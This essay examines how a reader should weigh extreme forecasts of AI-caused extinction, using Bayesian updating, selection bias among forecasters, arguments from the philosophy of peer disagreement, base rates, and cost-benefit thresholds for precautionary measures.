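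Our reader may similarly think that AI is either fairly safe, with a 2% risk of extinction, or dangerous, with a 50% risk. An overall risk of 5% then implies about a 6% chance that AI is dangerous. Treating the researcher's 99% as 99-to-1 evidence of danger raises that chance to 87% and the overall risk to 44%. More forecasts of 99% can't raise the overall risk above 50% unless the reader also raises the 50% estimate for the dangerous case.

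### One speaker out of two hundred

So far the reader has treated the researcher as someone they happened to ask, but in practice people hear about a 99% forecast because it is striking. Suppose there are 200 well-known thinkers, each with a 4% chance of forecasting 99% if the catastrophe is coming and a 2% chance if it isn't. If the reader picks one before knowing their views, and that person says 99%, the likelihood ratio is 2:1 and the reader moves from 5% to 9.5%.

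But a reader who hears only that someone among the 200 said 99% should barely update, because someone was almost certain to say it whether or not the catastrophe is coming. The chance that at least one person says 99% is 1 − 0.96^200, or 99.97%, if the catastrophe is coming, and 1 − 0.98^200, or 98.2%, if it isn't. The ratio is 1.02, which moves the reader from 5% to 5.1%.

Counting how many of the 200 say it is much more informative:

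| Number who say 99% | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:62 | 0.09% |
| 4 | 1:3.6 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 1.2:1 | 5.8% |
| 8 | 4.9:1 | 20% |
| 10 | 20:1 | 52% |

If the catastrophe were coming, we would expect to find eight such people, so finding eight is evidence for it and finding four is evidence against it. A journalist could still write an alarming article about those four, so the reader needs to know how many people were asked, including those whose answers were not striking enough to report.

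The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes the 200 people formed their opinions independently. If their opinions contain only as much information as 100 independent ones, the ratio for eight people falls to about 2.2:1 and the reader ends up at 10%.

The existential risk tournament gives a more complete picture of opinion than any list of famous people's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of its AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. They still suspect that selection bias inflates the estimates in such surveys, because people often become AI researchers out of a belief that AI can change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that worry about extinction.

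Readers also see forecasts only from people who choose to publish them. Out of 1,000 informed people, 50 might be nearly certain of catastrophe and 200 nearly certain of safety. If half of the first group publish a number but only one in 20 of the second group do, the public will hear from 25 worried people and ten unworried ones, even though the second group is four times as large.

### Reasons the reader has already counted

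Multiplying odds is right only for evidence that the reader doesn't already have. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of three friends in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. If they know nothing else about Saturday, each will give it an 80% chance of sun. Multiplying their odds would count the same climate three times and give 98.5%. With a neutral point of 80%, the combined forecast stays at 80%.

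Now suppose the reader was at 1% until the narrow-target argument for extinction moved them to 5%, multiplying their odds by 5.2. If the researcher gives this argument the same weight, it accounts for the same factor in the researcher's 99:1 odds. Only the remaining factor of 19 is new to the reader, and it takes them to 50% instead of 84%. That factor might come from experience with unreleased AI models, for example.

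The researcher may also have no other evidence and find the argument far stronger than the reader does. The reader then learns no new fact about AI, only that an informed person judged the same argument differently. That matters to the extent that the reader might have misjudged the argument.

Speakers may also have already counted each other's evidence. In another of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, two people who each say 60% share their views, multiply their odds and both reach 69%. A third person, at 80%, then hears both reports. Multiplying her odds by both of theirs gives 95%, but this counts each person's evidence twice. Giving each report half weight, by taking the square root of its odds, gives the correct 90%. If colleagues have debated AI for years and now all say 99%, their forecasts need a similar discount, although nobody knows how large it should be.

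*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows that laypeople can sometimes use the multiplicative rule to resolve disagreements between experts. Under this rule, if a reader who starts at 5% hears 99% from one expert and 1% from another, the two claims cancel out and the reader stays at 5%. Moving halfway toward each new number works much less well, because the result depends on the order. The reader would end at 26.5% after hearing 99% first, but at 51% after hearing 1% first.

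The rule helps much less when one person says 99% and three say 1%. If all four started at 50% and have separate evidence, the reader should fall from 5% to 0.0005%. If they started at 5% instead, the reader should rise to 41%, or to 95% if the three who say 1% all rely on the same evidence. The reader has to find out why each person gave their number, because the same four numbers can justify near-certainty in either direction.

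### Disagreement with an equal

An "epistemic peer" is someone with the same evidence as you and equally good judgment. The philosopher Elga defends the equal weight view, which says that when a peer disagrees with you, you should not favor your own opinion just because it is yours. If you and a peer disagree about who won a horse race, you should think that each of you is equally likely to be right. Otherwise, after many such disagreements, you could conclude that you were the better judge without ever checking a result.

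Accepting the forecaster as an equal doesn't settle how far the reader should move from 5%. Equal weight is often taken to mean a plain average, which would put the reader at 52%. Averaging the log odds gives 70%, and multiplying the odds gives 84%. Easwaran and colleagues point out that a rule can treat two people alike without averaging.

Elga also lets the circumstances of a disagreement affect how much weight each side gets. If two friends split a modest dinner bill and one calculates $28 each while the other calculates $280, the first may reasonably think the second is wrong, because answers that look absurd usually are wrong. But if each finds the other's answer absurd, and each has turned out to be wrong about half the time in such cases, the two answers should again get equal weight. In much of the argument about AI, each side finds the other's answer absurd, but there are no settled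 cases to show which side is usually wrong.

People who disagree about AI extinction also tend to disagree about related questions, such as how fast AI will improve and whether governments will act. Elga discusses two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and most of the moral questions connected with it. Ann doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion because she thinks Beth is wrong about the rest. If Ann sets all those questions aside, she has too little left to judge Beth's reliability. This reasoning means people don't have to give up every controversial opinion, but it also allows both camps in the AI debate to discount each other and keep their estimates.

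Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, offers a more useful test for an outsider, which is to look for an explanation of the disagreement that doesn't rely on the disputed reasoning. If a friend thinks her child is the best violinist in the school, you can discount her opinion because parents are generally biased, without first deciding how well the child plays. Similarly, the reader could discount the 99% because of the researcher's record of overconfident forecasts, but not merely because the reader thinks the answer is wrong.

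Christensen uses two cases to show that a claim's extremeness doesn't determine whether you should revise your own view. In the first, a friend says that each person's share of a restaurant bill is $450, which is more than the whole bill. You can stick to your own answer, because comparing a share with the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic. In the second, the odds against a friend's lottery ticket winning are a million to one. You add up three numbers on the ticket and find that it lost, but your friend adds up the same numbers and says that it won. Here you should become much less confident that it lost, despite the odds.

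Bayes' rule explains the lottery case. If each of you gets one sum in 100 wrong, and a wrong total is equally likely to be any of a million numbers, your friend would almost never reach the winning number by accident. The disagreement is about 990,000 times as likely with a win as without one, which brings the chance of a win to about 50%. A forecast of 99% is different because people can easily reach it by mistake. The extinction argument also has no check like comparing a share with the total, so neither camp can quickly show that the other must be wrong.

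Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two people misread it and say 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view, it would be reasonable for them to average their opinions and settle on 80%. Kelly thinks people should base their beliefs on both the evidence and the opinions. Mathematicians with a correct proof should become less confident if every colleague rejects it, but the proof still gives them some reason to believe the result. Opinions matter more as the number of independent peers grows.

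Kelly is right that the reader should return to the arguments, but that doesn't help someone who can't tell which side has judged them correctly. None of the three philosophers would require the reader to accept 99%, though all would object to ignoring the forecast if the researcher is as well informed and careful as the reader.

### What to shrink toward

A reader who distrusts an extreme probability will usually shrink it toward a more ordinary value, and the result depends on which value they choose. On the log-odds scale, moving 99% halfway to 50% gives 91%, moving it halfway to 5% gives 70%, and moving it halfway to 0.1% gives 24%.

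The starting point matters just as much when the reader treats the claim as evidence. With the quiz ratio of 2.7:1, the results are:

| Starting probability | After hearing 99% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 73% |

The two camps dispute the base rate, so each can claim that the other's number needs shrinking. Narayanan and Kapoor list several groups of events that people have proposed as comparable, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that none of these is much help in predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

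A reader who is unsure of the base rate can average several. Giving equal weight to 0.1% and 9.9% produces a starting probability of 5%, which the reader can update as usual if the claim is equally informative under both. But the starting probability should not already reflect the claim. A reader who borrows the LEAP experts' 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 has already counted the worried researchers' arguments to some extent, since the experts had heard them. It is safer to start from the probability one held before hearing from either camp, and to repeat the calculation starting from 1% and 20%.

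### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some critics would reject the whole calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of good forecasts. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters of AI extinction have no such data or theory, and their records cover very different events.

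A forecaster's track record is also weak evidence of how well they judge tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reliably identifying the better forecaster would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

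Those numbers depend on the mix of questions. If every event had a true chance of one in a million, 300 questions on which nothing happened would favor the better forecaster by about 20 to 1. Forecasts of extinction still can't be tested this way, because nobody has 300 independent risks of that kind to score.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) doubts that exchanging these numbers leads to useful conversations. Harford describes a computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think about what form it would take. Even with a perfect forecast, the company wouldn't have known whether customers would want its mainframes or laptops and game consoles. Someone who knew the probability of extinction likewise wouldn't know from it which safeguards to build. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and warn people without giving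 a number.

One reader replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that uncertainty also counts against their own position. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but it is hard to be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They also use numbers to make their own views clear. When Lina Khan called a 15% chance of doom optimistic, they responded that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which implies a figure near 0.015%.

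If the researcher's 99% is meaningless, it has a likelihood ratio of 1, and Bayes' rule leaves the reader at 5%. But the reader reached the 5% by the same kind of judgment, so the same criticism applies to it. A reader who accepts the criticism should work with a wide range instead of treating 5% as reliable.

### The same steps for a claim of 0.01%

A reader who applies these doubts only to alarming forecasts is biased toward reassurance. A forecast of 0.01% would be a stronger claim than the researcher's 99%, because it means being 99.99% confident that there will be no catastrophe. When people gave 10,000:1 odds that their quiz answers were right, they were right only 6.7 times for every error.

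| Method | After hearing 99% | After hearing 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Complete deference | 99% | 0.01% |
| Multiplicative rule at face value | 84% | 0.0005% |
| Discount to what quiz answers earned | 12% | 0.8% |
| Linear pool, 10% weight | 14% | 4.5% |
| Log-odds pool, 10% weight | 10% | 2.7% |
| Hearing that someone among 200 said it | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| Finding that 8 of the 200 say it | 20% | 1.1% |

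(The last two rows assume that people say 0.01% twice as often if no catastrophe is coming.)

The linear pool handles probabilities near zero poorly. Here it more than triples the reader's odds after the alarming claim but lowers them by only about a tenth after the reassuring one.

The other corrections also apply to a skeptic's forecast. Someone who has dismissed every warning about every technology has a low neutral point. If that point is 1%, a forecast of 0.01% from them counts as evidence of about 100:1 against catastrophe, instead of 9,999:1. A skeptic who points out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity adds nothing for a reader who started at 5% partly for that reason. The reader also has to allow for the chance that the skeptic's argument is flawed, as with Kaveh's.

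Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who want policies that restrict others' freedom must justify their probabilities, while people who oppose the restrictions don't carry the same burden. That principle is about when governments may use force, and it can be right whether the risk is 0.01% or 20%, so it gives our reader no reason to choose the lower number.

### When the remaining spread changes a decision

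A reader who is still unsure whether to end up near 1%, 5% or 20% can follow Karger's advice and try several numbers in the decision to see when the difference matters. A measure that would reduce the risk by a tenth, for example from 5% to 4.5%, is worthwhile if it costs less than a tenth of the risk multiplied by the value of what the catastrophe would destroy.

| Cost of the measure | Worthwhile if the risk is above | At 0.8% | At 5% | At 12% | At 84% |
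|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% of the loss | 0.2% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1% of the loss | 10% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5% of the loss | 50% | No | No | No | Yes |

The cheapest measure is worth taking even for a reader who has just heard the skeptic. The most expensive is worth taking only for a reader who accepts the 99% almost as stated. The choice between ignoring the researcher and applying the quiz discount changes only the decision about the middle measure.

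The probability in this calculation has to be the risk without the measure. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's article gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If we are sure we would deflect it, the chance that it kills us is close to zero, but that isn't a reason to cancel the deflection. A low forecast for AI may also assume that people will take the precautions whose value is in dispute.

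When a decision does depend on the spread, the reader can ask both camps what they expect to see in the next few years. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters to find events that would change their estimates of extinction risk. One such event was AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. Eight superforecasters then rated the resulting questions. Those that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites, but the best question overall scored only about 6% of the maximum.

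Suppose the reader gives such an event a 10% chance and would move from 5% to 20% if it happened. Their probability must fall to 3.3% if it doesn't, so that the average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 5%. The event would make the middle measure worthwhile, so the reader could wait for it before adopting the measure, provided the measure would still work after the event.
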